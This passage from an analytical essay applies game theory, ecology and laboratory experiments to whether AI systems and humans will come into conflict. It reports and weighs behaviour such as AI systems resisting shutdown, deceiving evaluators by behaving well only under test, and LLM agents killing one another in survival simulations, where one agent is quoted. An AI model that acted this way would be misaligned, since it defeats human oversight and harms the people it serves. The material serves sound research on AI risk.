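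The effect is weaker where losers get another chance. Speckled wood butterflies hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor, which disappear within hours while new ones form elsewhere. Deference to age can also last, because young animals that give way now can expect others to give way to them later. Grafen concludes that ownership can settle only disputes that don't matter very much to the animals. If A permanently owned the shared site and B could live nowhere else, B would have no reason to respect A's ownership. A rule that left B a reliable share could hold, however.

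He also warns that peaceful retreats can be misleading. A landless animal may test many owners and withdraw each time, until it finds the weakest and fights it in earnest. An observer would record many peacefully settled disputes and one fight, although all are part of one strategy for taking a territory. This strategy resembles the armed waiting of the strong claim more than retaliation does.

How far a fight goes also depends on how much each side's future is worth. In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modelled contests that end when one animal gives up or dies, and found that an important factor was the value of the prize relative to the value of the future. In a simpler case than theirs, suppose an animal could fight to the death at even odds for a prize of 40. If the rest of its life is worth 100, it does better to retreat and keep that 100, because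 fighting would get it (100 + 40)/2 = 70 on average. If the rest of its life is worth only 20, fighting is better, with an average of 30. The AI in Saklakov's model that expects humans to switch it off soon is in much the same position as the animal in the second case.

### Repeated encounters

The Hawk–Dove game assumes that two animals never meet again after an encounter. If the same agents do meet again, they can reward cooperation and punish defection. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an agent gets 5 for robbing a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if it is robbed. Suppose A and B play this game repeatedly, and each counts the next round w times as much as the present one. This weight, called the shadow of the future, is smaller if the agents are impatient or may never meet again.

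If B cooperates until A defects and then defects forever, A can expect

value of cooperating = 3/(1 − w), and value of defecting = 5 + w/(1 − w).

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, that is, if w is at least one half. Nobody has to enforce an agreement, although constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The players must also not know which round is last. If they did, both would defect in it, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

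This calculation assumes that B survives to retaliate. Suppose instead that A's first defection destroys B, and that A then earns x in every later round. Cooperation now requires 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + wx. If x is 2, w, the weight on the next round, must be at least two thirds. If x is 3 or more, A does better by attacking however patient it is.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated game. Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, won both. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod attributed the success of programs to never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving, and following a pattern that was easy to recognize. Tit for Tat can never outscore its partner in a match, but it won the tournaments because both programs usually scored well in its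 matches.

Tit for Tat deters robbery less than permanent punishment does. A partner that robs it, accepts one punishment and robs it again gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, so w has to be at least two thirds for steady cooperation to pay as well. Tit for Tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two such players defects by accident, they take turns robbing each other and average 2.5 instead of 3. Generous Tit for Tat, a later champion, avoids this by sometimes ignoring a defection. With these payoffs, very patient players can forgive up to a third of defections without making exploitation profitable.

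Repeated interaction makes lasting peace possible among selfish agents but does not guarantee it. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every setting. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that in evolving populations, changes in the mutation rate, the rate at which players are replaced, or memory could switch the outcome from cooperation to defection.

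### Extortion and generosity

Mutual cooperation can also benefit one player more than the other. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that fix a relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. If A uses one of these strategies, A's long-run gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times B's. A cooperates with probability 11/13 after both have cooperated, 1/2 after B has robbed A, 7/26 after A has robbed B, and never after both have defected. B does best by cooperating every time, even though this earns B only about 1.91 per round while A earns about 3.73.

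Extortion works much less well when it is common. Two players using this strategy end up defecting against each other and get 1 each, while an unconditional cooperator gets 1.91 against an extortioner. In a population of only extortioners and unconditional cooperators, the payoffs would resemble those of the Hawk–Dove game, and the mix would settle at about 44 percent extortioners.

With more strategies available, large populations tend to become more cooperative. In 2013 Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that generous strategies, which bear more than half of any shortfall from the payoffs of full cooperation, can persist and even dominate in large evolving populations, whereas extortion does well only in very small ones. Population size matters because a strategy's success depends on how its score compares with others'. In a population of two, an extortioner outscores its only rival,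 but in a large one it also competes with pairs of cooperators that each earn 3.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* that extortioners can help large populations become more cooperative. Extortioners make cooperation the best reply for selfish players, and then decline in number. The cooperation that follows isn't permanent, because the population moves in cycles.

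People often refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), participants played against either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored every person they played against but earned less than the generous partners did, because people held back cooperation even at their own expense. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an exception, in which punishment is a weaker deterrent because agents gain from outscoring a partner as well as from scoring well.

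Some strategies protect a player without exploiting anyone. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search for "friendly rivals", strategies that cooperate fully with each other but never let an opponent score more than they do. One of them, CAPRI, outcompeted other strategies in simulated evolution under various conditions.

Learning programs have also found cooperative strategies. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (December 2025) describes one that bases each move on the previous two rounds. It spread through mixed populations and raised the general level of cooperation. But in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) found that some of the strategies they evolved used an opening sequence of moves as a "handshake" to recognise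 their own kind, and that these were the best at keeping invaders out. Selection can therefore favour peace within a group without extending it to outsiders.

### Dying out without a fight

Ecologists also study how species lose out when they compete for the same resources. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same food supply, and one of them died out. The ecologist Garrett Hardin summed up the principle in 1960 as "complete competitors cannot coexist". Ecologists usually work out under what conditions a species will die out with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra.

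Suppose a site can support 100 members of species 1 or 80 of species 2 if either lives there alone. These are their carrying capacities. With N₁ and N₂ for their numbers, growth per member is proportional to

species 1: 1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/100

species 2: 1 − (N₂ + bN₁)/80.

The competition coefficient a measures how much one member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, compared with one more member of species 1 itself. The coefficient b measures the effect of species 1 on species 2 in the same way. If both are 0.5, growth stops when N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 80, so the species coexist at 80 and 40. If b rises to 0.9, a full population of species 1 uses as much of what species 2 needs as 90 members of species 2 would. The site can support only 80 members of species 2, so species 2 dies out even though neither species attacks the other.

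The general test for coexistence is whether each species can recover when it is rare and its competitor is common. Here species 2 can recover if b is below 0.8, and species 1 can if a is below 1.25. If both coefficients were 1.5, neither could recover, and whichever species started with a large enough lead would take the whole site. Intelligent agents in that position would have a strong reason to get ahead early.

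The ecologist Peter Chesson restated the conditions for coexistence in terms of two quantities. Niche overlap measures how far the species limit each other as much as they limit themselves, and the fitness ratio measures how much better one copes with competition overall. Coexistence requires the fitness ratio to lie between the overlap and 1 divided by the overlap. For this pair of species,

overlap = √(ab), and fitness ratio = (100/80) × √(b/a).

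With both coefficients at 0.5, the overlap is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.25, well below the limit of 2. When b rises to 0.9, the overlap rises to 0.67, which lowers the limit to 1.49, and the ratio rises to 1.68, above the limit. A better competitor can therefore coexist with a worse one if their needs differ enough. If their needs overlap completely, one excludes the other unless they are exactly equal competitors.

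Competitive exclusion shows that a struggle for survival need not involve fighting, since an agent can die out because a peaceful neighbour uses resources better. But unlike *Paramecium*, an intelligent agent might foresee this. If it expects to die out in peace, it has little to lose by fighting, like Grafen's landless animals. Its neighbour can then prevent an attack only by credibly promising to leave it enough to survive.

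### Helping and harming close neighbours

Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, showed that competition among neighbours can cancel the advantage that cooperation gains when relatives live close together. In his model, N females breed on each patch. An altruistic female gives up c offspring so that the females on her patch, including her, have b more in total. Each daughter stays on the patch with probability s and otherwise moves to a distant one. The daughters on each patch then compete for its N breeding places.

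Staying at home makes neighbours related but also makes relatives compete. In the asexual version of the model, where daughters are copies of their mothers, altruism spreads if

−c + bR − s²(b − c)R > 0.

Here R is the average relatedness between a female and an offspring born on her patch. The last term accounts for the native offspring that the extra ones push out. If five females share a patch and 80 percent of daughters stay, R is about 0.41. If an act then loses the helper 1 offspring and creates 4, the benefit to relatives is 1.64, which exceeds her loss, but crowding takes away 0.79, so the total is −0.15. Taylor proves that altruism spreads only if b/N is greater than c, whatever the values of N and s, which means that the helper's own share of the benefit must exceed her loss.

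This doesn't mean that selection favours harming neighbours. Taylor reports more generally that, in evenly structured populations, a breeding female's overall success does not depend on how she directly affects her neighbours' fitness. Sacrificing some of her own fitness to harm them therefore benefits her no more than sacrificing it to help them. Exchange can still spread when it benefits both sides.

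The exact cancellation also depends on timing and other details. Taylor notes that selection favours helping more easily just before offspring disperse, when its benefits can leave the patch. *Population viscosity can promote the evolution of altruistic sterile helpers and eusociality* describes a model in which limited movement favours workers that never breed. Closeness therefore gives agents at one site an extra reason to help each other if cooperation produces something they can use elsewhere or increases what the site provides, but not if it only adds competitors for the same places.

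### Hendrycks's argument about AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. By selfish behaviour he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends harm. This definition covers much more than fighting. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless often counts as selfish, and so does one that is generous to other AI systems but not to people.

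To support the first premise, Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems differ in their designs and goals, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers adopt some more than others. Hendrycks then argues that competition will make this selection strong. Companies that let AI systems make decisions will outcompete those that insist on human checks. Systems that are hard to switch off will tend to outlast those that are easier to switch off. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it.

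The argument for the second premise begins with animal behavior. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which lets them mate sooner with the mothers. Hendrycks accepts that evolution also produces cooperation, but he thinks the usual mechanisms won't protect people from AI systems. Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer, and people seldom cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. Kinship won't help either, because people are more closely related to cows than to AI systems. Groups made up only of AI systems may also outcompete groups that include people.

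The repeated prisoner's dilemma supports Hendrycks's point about reciprocity, since an agent that does just as well alone has no reason to spare its partner. It gives less support to the claim that selection produces selfishness in general, because the same model can favour generosity when partners stay useful to each other. Hendrycks expects that reciprocity could emerge among AI systems, but he warns that evolutionary arms races could leave them in perpetual conflict.

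Hendrycks hopes to weaken the selection pressure through safety research and international cooperation. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which systems spread. The economic rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would help most once people can no longer easily select or remove AI systems, a situation Hendrycks is trying to prevent.

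### Who does the selecting?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some kinds spread more than others, including selective breeding, but the tendency towards selfishness belongs to blind selection, which nobody directs. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are likewise domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Domesticated systems could still be dangerous, because an army could breed them to kill, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

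Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He replies that the people formally in charge often have little choice, because they must select whatever keeps them competitive, and that they may fail to notice selfish traits in a system that behaves well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that for the process to be truly Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

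*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized Hendrycks for offering only verbal arguments where a model would be useful. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) provides one. In its model, AI systems design their successors, while people control fitness by deciding how much computing power each system's descendants get. Because a design can differ greatly from its parent, fitness need not rise over time and can fall to zero. Long-run success depends on how well a whole line of descendants keeps producing successful designs. If fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a faithful copy of itself, fitness approaches the highest level that the process can reach.

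Harris's model partly supports Hendrycks, even though people do all the selecting. If a system's fitness depends on both its real ability and its success at fooling human evaluators, selection favours both. Suppose an honest design scores 8 for ability, while another scores 7 but gains 3 more by deception. If each reproduces in proportion to its total score, the deceptive design can grow from 1 percent of the population to a majority in 21 generations. This can happen without anyone wanting deception and without the systems having any prior desire to survive. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. His model leaves out communication between AI systems and doesn't let them respond to each other's behaviour, so it shows how harmful traits could spread but not whether systems with those traits would fight.

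*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies training as the most salient selection pressure on present AI systems. Training repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to improve its score on some objective. Whether training favours conflict depends on that objective, much as the success of extortion depends on whether players gain by outscoring their partners.

In 2026 the argument turned to how long people will keep control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises in an open environment. They think evolvable AI may emerge soon from current trends. Boudry replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the danger is further off than they suggest, though he and Friederich agree that AI systems reproducing and competing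 without supervision could be a grave danger. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) invokes the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious harm. The principle is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't settle how likely the danger is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh ask for measurable tests that both sides could use to check when a deployed system has become capable of evolving.

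### Do AI systems inherit and vary like animals?

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that AI development resembles biological evolution closely enough to support Hendrycks's prediction. Animals mostly inherit small random changes from one or two parents. GPT-4, they point out, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself. AI developers plan their changes, borrow ideas from rivals and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, so there may be no separate lineages in which selfishness could gradually accumulate.

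Hendrycks replies that selection needs only some resemblance between successive versions, which imitation provides. He is right that this satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but we can infer little from that about how strong selection will be or what it will favour. The objection about GPT-4 has also weakened, because by 2026 Harris could describe AI systems as playing a substantial and growing part in designing their successors.

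Planned changes could speed up the evolution of AI systems. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, notes in its account of the paper on evolvable AI that such systems could pass on traits acquired during use and deliberately improve themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models how inheriting acquired improvements changes the speed of adaptation. The paper also cites a companion paper by Lo and Zhao on when selection in mixed populations of people and AI systems produces AI behaviour that benefits people, and whether that behaviour lasts. Faster adaptation could spread helpful behaviour as quickly as harmful behaviour.

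### Do AI systems need what people need?

Hendrycks compares the fitness of people and AI systems mainly by their abilities. Computers work faster, learn from more material and copy themselves more easily, so he expects AI systems to act like an invasive species and displace people. But in the Lotka–Volterra equations, superior ability leads to exclusion only if the competitors' needs overlap enough. People need food, water and a mild climate, while AI systems need chips and electricity. Both use land, energy and money, but an AI system's superior ability at mathematics doesn't by itself reduce people's food supply.

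Mutual dependence could reduce the conflict further. In the equations, a partner that helps more than it competes has a negative competition coefficient, so its growth raises the other side's numbers. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes research on whether people and AI systems could become so interdependent that they evolve as a single unit, as the partners that formed the first complex cells did. The institute says the outcome depends on how societies govern the technology.

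But the current differences between what people and AI systems need may not last. A growing population of AI systems could put power stations on land that people now farm, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to need people less over time. If AI systems were species 1 in the earlier example and people were species 2, people would survive at a coefficient of 0.5 but die out at 0.9, even if no AI system ever attacked anyone. Nobody has measured the real coefficient, which depends partly on decisions about land, energy and ownership that people can still make.

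## Experiments with people who have no one to enforce agreements

Laboratory experiments can test some of these models by letting people earn money, steal it and fight over it when nobody will enforce their agreements. An experimenter can change one condition, such as how long a game is likely to last, and see whether people fight more. But the amount of fighting in a laboratory is a poor guide to the amount elsewhere. Most participants are students, they usually lose a few dollars at most when defeated, nobody dies, and people can choose only from the actions the experimenter provides.

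### Theft and defence in small societies

In 2008 the economists Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson published an experiment on what they called "Hobbesian jungles", in which people could earn, steal or defend themselves. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, 2009) extended that experiment with 72 students at George Mason University, divided into 12 societies of six. The students sat at separate computers and did not know who the others were.

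Each person started with between 19 and 29 units, depending on their score in a quiz. A unit earned money every second unless its owner had turned it into a weapon or a defence. If an attacker had o units of weapons and the target had d units of defence, the attack succeeded with probability o/(o + d) and usually took one unit. Ten units of weapons beat five units of defence two times in three, and a single unit always succeeded against someone with no defence. Everyone could see how many weapons and defences the others held, send public messages and give units away. In half of the societies, people could also form groups, which pooled their members' defences and let them lend each other weapons. Sessions lasted 40 minutes, but people didn't know this in advance, so they couldn't plan a last-minute raid.

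People made $14.50 on average, but would have made about $44 if everyone had left their units earning. Over a session, an average of 35.1 percent of units were earning money in the societies without groups and 27.7 percent in those with groups. People had the rest in weapons or defences, or were moving them from one use to another. There were only six societies of each kind, so chance could easily explain the difference. But the result gives no support to the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that people without a state could create order by forming protective associations. In one society, all six people joined the same group and went on robbing each other as much as before.

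Even so, complete peace, with every unit earning, arose in two of the six societies with groups and two of the six without. In the most peaceful society, one person proposed a truce very early, and everyone stopped fighting within the first third of the session. Someone later stole a unit, but the victim immediately took one back, and nobody stole again. People also returned units they had stolen before the truce. Much as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, peace lasted because a thief could expect the victim to retaliate.

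The six societies without groups had very different results under the same rules. Two kept an average of 60.6 and 88.2 percent of their units earning, while the other four kept between 11.6 and 21.8 percent. In all six, including the four that did badly, at least one person pointed out that they would earn more if everyone stopped stealing. In one of those four, several people agreed to a truce, but one person would not commit to it, and the stealing continued. Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races, in which a few hostile players can make everyone arm, describes a similar problem.

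Talking alone was not enough to bring peace. Powell and Wilson's participants could not send messages, yet their eight societies did about as well on average as the six that could talk but not form groups. Smith and colleagues attribute success to a shared sense of common interest, the prospect of punishment for anyone who broke the agreement, and leaders who kept pressing for a truce. This explanation fits the transcripts, but the experiment did not test it, because nobody assigned leaders to only some of the societies.

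Groups may even have made a general peace harder to imagine. Someone proposed such a peace in only three of the six societies with groups. People in these six societies used the words "they" and "them" about ten times per session, compared with fewer than two in the other societies, which suggests that they paid more attention to rivals. Rival groups could still make peace. In one society, a member of each of two groups persuaded their own side to accept a truce. One of these negotiators first asked the other side to put away its weapons as a sign of good faith, a small example of the costly reassurance that Kydd studied.

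The anarchy in these societies was incomplete. The experimenters guaranteed that nobody could steal another person's weapons, and the instructions said that anyone who made threats in the chat would lose all their earnings. The rule against threats may have prevented some extortion but also made deterrence harder. Some people hinted at punishment anyway. When one person kept some defences after a truce, another said it would be unwise to be "against everyone else".

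### Does the weaker side fight harder?

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that the poorer side in a conflict often gains ground on the richer one, because it has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. He called this the paradox of power. If fighting always made the strong stronger instead, it would tend to end with one agent in control.

Suppose A has 20 units and B has 10. Each can use its units for production or for fighting, and they divide everything they produce in proportion to how much each puts into fighting. In equilibrium, each puts 7.5 units into fighting, which is three quarters of B's units but less than two fifths of A's. Together they produce 15 units and get 7.5 each, so B catches up with A, but both have less than if they had produced in peace and kept their own output. B fights hard because a share of A's large output is worth more to it than its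 own production.

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested Hirshleifer's model in 24 experiments with 279 participants. People's choices were much closer to the selfish equilibrium than to the choices that would have given the two sides the highest total income. They cooperated somewhat more when they kept the same partner, and somewhat more in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole. Repeated dealings seem to have reduced the fighting but not ended it.

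The richer side can still pull ahead, but according to *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008), only if conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in effort brings a much larger share of the income. If A spends 10 units on fighting and B spends 8, a less decisive conflict might divide the income 56 to 44 and a more decisive one 71 to 29.

The rules for winning supporters also affect whether competition for power leads to something close to domination or to rough equality. *Ruling the Roost* (2024) describes contests in which six players competed for a series of prizes. With patronage, the use of favours to gain support, the top-ranked player won almost half of the prizes and the bottom-ranked player won 2 percent. Without patronage, their shares were 20 and 13 percent, and winning one prize made a player less likely to win later ones.

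Unequal strength can also affect whether a fight starts. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) had people bargain, with conflict as the alternative to a deal. When the two sides chose their own demands, conflict was more likely the less equal their strengths were, but the balance of strength made no difference when the rules supplied a proposed division. Inequality can therefore make it harder to agree on a division, though it can also reduce fear, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. Its overall effect may depend on whether fear or bargaining is the greater problem.

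### When a longer future leads to more fighting

In a 2005 experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the economist Pedro Dal Bó found that people cooperated more when another round was more likely. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) used the same probabilities in a different game and found that people cooperated less when another round was more likely.

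The experiment paired 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in a series of matches. In each round, the pair competed for a prize of 100 points, and each had to spend 30 points on arms. If they split the prize, each was left with 20 points for the round. If either chose to fight, they fought, and each had an even chance of winning. The fight destroyed 30 points of the first round's prize, and the winner took the other 70. In every later round, the winner received the full 100 points without spending anything on arms, and the loser got nothing. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the match would continue.

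| Chance of another round | Average points each if both settle | Average points each if they fight | People who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27 percent | 51 percent |
| 50 percent | 40 | 55 | 63 percent | 13 percent |
| 75 percent | 80 | 155 | 66 percent | 8 percent |

A fight destroys 30 points once, while peace uses up 60 points on arms in every later round. If each round has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, a pair can expect one more round on average, so fighting saves an average of 60 points on arms. Fighting is the better choice on average whenever the chance of another round is above one third. A defeated rival cannot retaliate, so a longer future makes victory more valuable instead of encouraging cooperation, as it usually does in repeated games.

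Most participants seem to have understood this. When McBride and Skaperdas asked afterwards, 52 of the 72 said they had been more likely to fight when the match was more likely to continue, and gave a reason. But even when there was no future to gain, people chose to fight more than a quarter of the time, and five people never chose to fight.

The experiment is good evidence that a long future can encourage attack when victory is permanent, staying armed in peacetime uses up a lot of resources, and nobody can agree to disarm. It does not show how often all three conditions hold elsewhere. If arms had taken just 5 points from each person per round, fighting would have earned more on average only when the chance of another round was above 75 percent. The participants also chose only once per match, so they could not build trust and then reduce their arms together. In two of the three sessions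 40 points were worth a dollar, so someone who lost a fight was down 75 cents, and soon had a new partner. People who could lose their lives might be more reluctant to risk a fight, but they might also be more afraid of leaving a rival alive.

*The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on this experiment, questions the assumption that a fight destroys the same amount however heavily both sides are armed. If more weapons mean more destruction, cooperation becomes more likely. Heavier arms then mean that keeping the peace takes more resources, but also that a fight leaves less for the winner.

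A long future can also encourage fighting by making a coming shift in power more important. Tingley tested this part of Fearon's theory in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). In each period, person A proposed how to divide a dollar, and person B could accept or fight. A fight took 20 cents from each, and the winner kept the whole dollar in that period and every later one. A's chance of winning was 30 percent in the first period and 70 percent from then on, so B was stronger at first but knew this would change.

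Suppose each period has a 70 percent chance of being followed by another. B can expect $2.13 on average by fighting at once. Even if A gives up the whole first dollar, B can expect only $1.56 from peace, because A will be strong enough to offer just 24 cents in each later period. So in theory B should reject every first offer. If the chance of another period is only 30 percent, B can expect 80 cents from fighting, and it should accept a first offer of 73 cents or more.

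Tingley ran each version with 36 people, who played two sets of matches. In the second set, participants in B's position rejected 63 percent of first offers when the future was long and 51 percent when it was short. Chance could explain that difference, but the difference was much clearer among offers of at least 70 cents, of which they rejected 61 percent when the future was long and 35 percent when it was short. In the first set, the overall rates were almost equal, at 54 and 55 percent, so people apparently needed practice to see the danger of a future shift in power.

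These results support the direction of Fearon's prediction more than its exact form. With a long future, people accepted more than a third of the offers that, under the theory, they should always refuse. With a short one, they often fought although a deal was possible, partly because A offered too little, an average of 63 cents even in the second set. Tingley suggests that experienced political leaders might behave more as the theory predicts, but the experiment did not include any.

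### Striking out of fear

In the experiments so far, an attacker could hope to take something from the victim. The pre-emptive strike game removes this motive. Each of two people can pay a small amount to make the other lose a larger amount, and if neither does, both keep all their money. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, found that the mere possibility of an attack led a significant proportion of participants to strike.

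Simunovic argues in *The Preemptive Strike Game* that people will pay to protect their remaining assets even when they would clearly do better by staying passive and have no good reason to expect an attack. But their fear may be more reasonable than this implies. Suppose a strike costs 10 units, takes 100 from the other person and prevents them from striking. Someone who thinks the chance of being attacked is above 10 percent then does better by striking first. If enough people are afraid, it becomes sensible to fear them, as in the models of mistrust.

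Spite could also explain the strikes, since some people might pay to see a stranger lose money. If the other person were unable to strike, a spiteful person would still attack, but a frightened one would have no reason to. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) found, in an experiment with 176 participants, that fear increased aggression and spite did not. Making a partner harmless, or visibly unable to strike first, therefore removes the motive for such attacks.

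In both of these experiments, participants attacked members of their own group about as often as members of the other group. But the researchers had used minimal groups, which have no history or rivalry. In *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?*, 1,153 Japanese participants played a game based on the pre-emptive strike game against either a Japanese opponent or an immigrant. This comparison involved a real social division, but it also showed no significant difference.

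Groups may be more dangerous than individuals. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) reports that earlier studies had found that people become greedier when they belong to a group and more fearful when they face one. Earlier experiments had shown that conflict makes people sacrifice more for their own group, but had not identified a dependable trigger for aggression against outsiders. *What Makes People Go to War?* (Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, 2015) showed that an experimenter can reliably provoke people to attack another group. Böhm and colleagues conclude that the attackers' intentions were defensive, whether they retaliated or struck pre-emptively.

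More recent work suggests that fear does not always lead to a strike. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) describes three experiments with a group version of the game. In the first, people who faced a potential threat felt intense fear, but also intense hope, and were no more or less likely to strike than others. It remains unclear when a threat frightens people without making them attack.

The pre-emptive strike game also lets frightened people only attack or do nothing. They cannot ask what the other person intends, buy a shield or move away. In the societies that Smith and colleagues studied, people who wanted a truce could propose one, watch the others put away their weapons and take back a stolen unit without restarting the fight. The game is therefore better evidence that fear alone can cause an attack than that frightened people would still attack if they had other ways to protect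 themselves.

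## Simulated worlds where AI agents can starve, share or attack

Researchers can also build a small world for AI agents and control how much food or other resources it contains. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained pairs of agents by trial and error to gather apples on a grid. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent for a while. Hits earned no points, so the only reason to fire was to have the apples to oneself. Agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents built on language models share a resource such as a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the remaining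 fish double each month up to that limit, so the agents can safely catch a total of 50 tons a month. They can talk after each catch, but they can't attack. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in only 53.3 percent of runs, and most models usually exhausted it within two months. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of these failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects.

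Neither study let language models kill each other or die. In a later study, *The Energy Society* (2026), an agent stops running once it has used up its budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything left in the shared pool. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a grid world where agents can starve or attack, and their instructions contain no advice on strategy. Newer models still have trouble with shared resources. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that in one version of a game based on GovSim, each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, averaged fewer than two surviving agents.

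### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step if it stays still and 2 if it moves. It gains 50 by reaching an energy source and dies when its energy runs out. It can also send messages, give energy to nearby agents, use 150 units to create a new agent, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The agents receive these rules but no instruction to survive.

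In a world with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked. GPT-4.1-mini agents reproduced often and shared little, but did not attack. Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side on a grid with no food and gave each 20 units of energy. If both stayed still, they would die after about 20 steps, but an agent that immediately killed the other could last about 40.

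These rules make fighting unusually attractive. As far as the instructions indicate, an attack wastes no energy, unlike a fight over A and B's shared site, so the killer gets everything the victim had. A deal would save no energy, and no division of the 40 units would keep both agents alive for long.

The table shows how often agents attacked or shared, both with the ordinary instructions and after Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

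| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

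One attacker told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died, even though they could kill, had every material reason to do so, and were running out of time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that cooperating agents are only waiting for a good opportunity to attack.

### Is this a survival instinct?

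Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models pick up a survival instinct from human writing, and that larger models are more aggressive. Their results give limited support to either claim, partly because they seem to have run very few trials. They don't say how many they ran for each model, but every rate in the table is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and spreads reported for sharing also fit six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary instructions and in one of six when told it was in a game. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 percent of the time. The attack rates of zero are also uncertain, because a model that had a one-in-three chance of attacking in each trial would still have about a 9 percent chance of not attacking in any of six.

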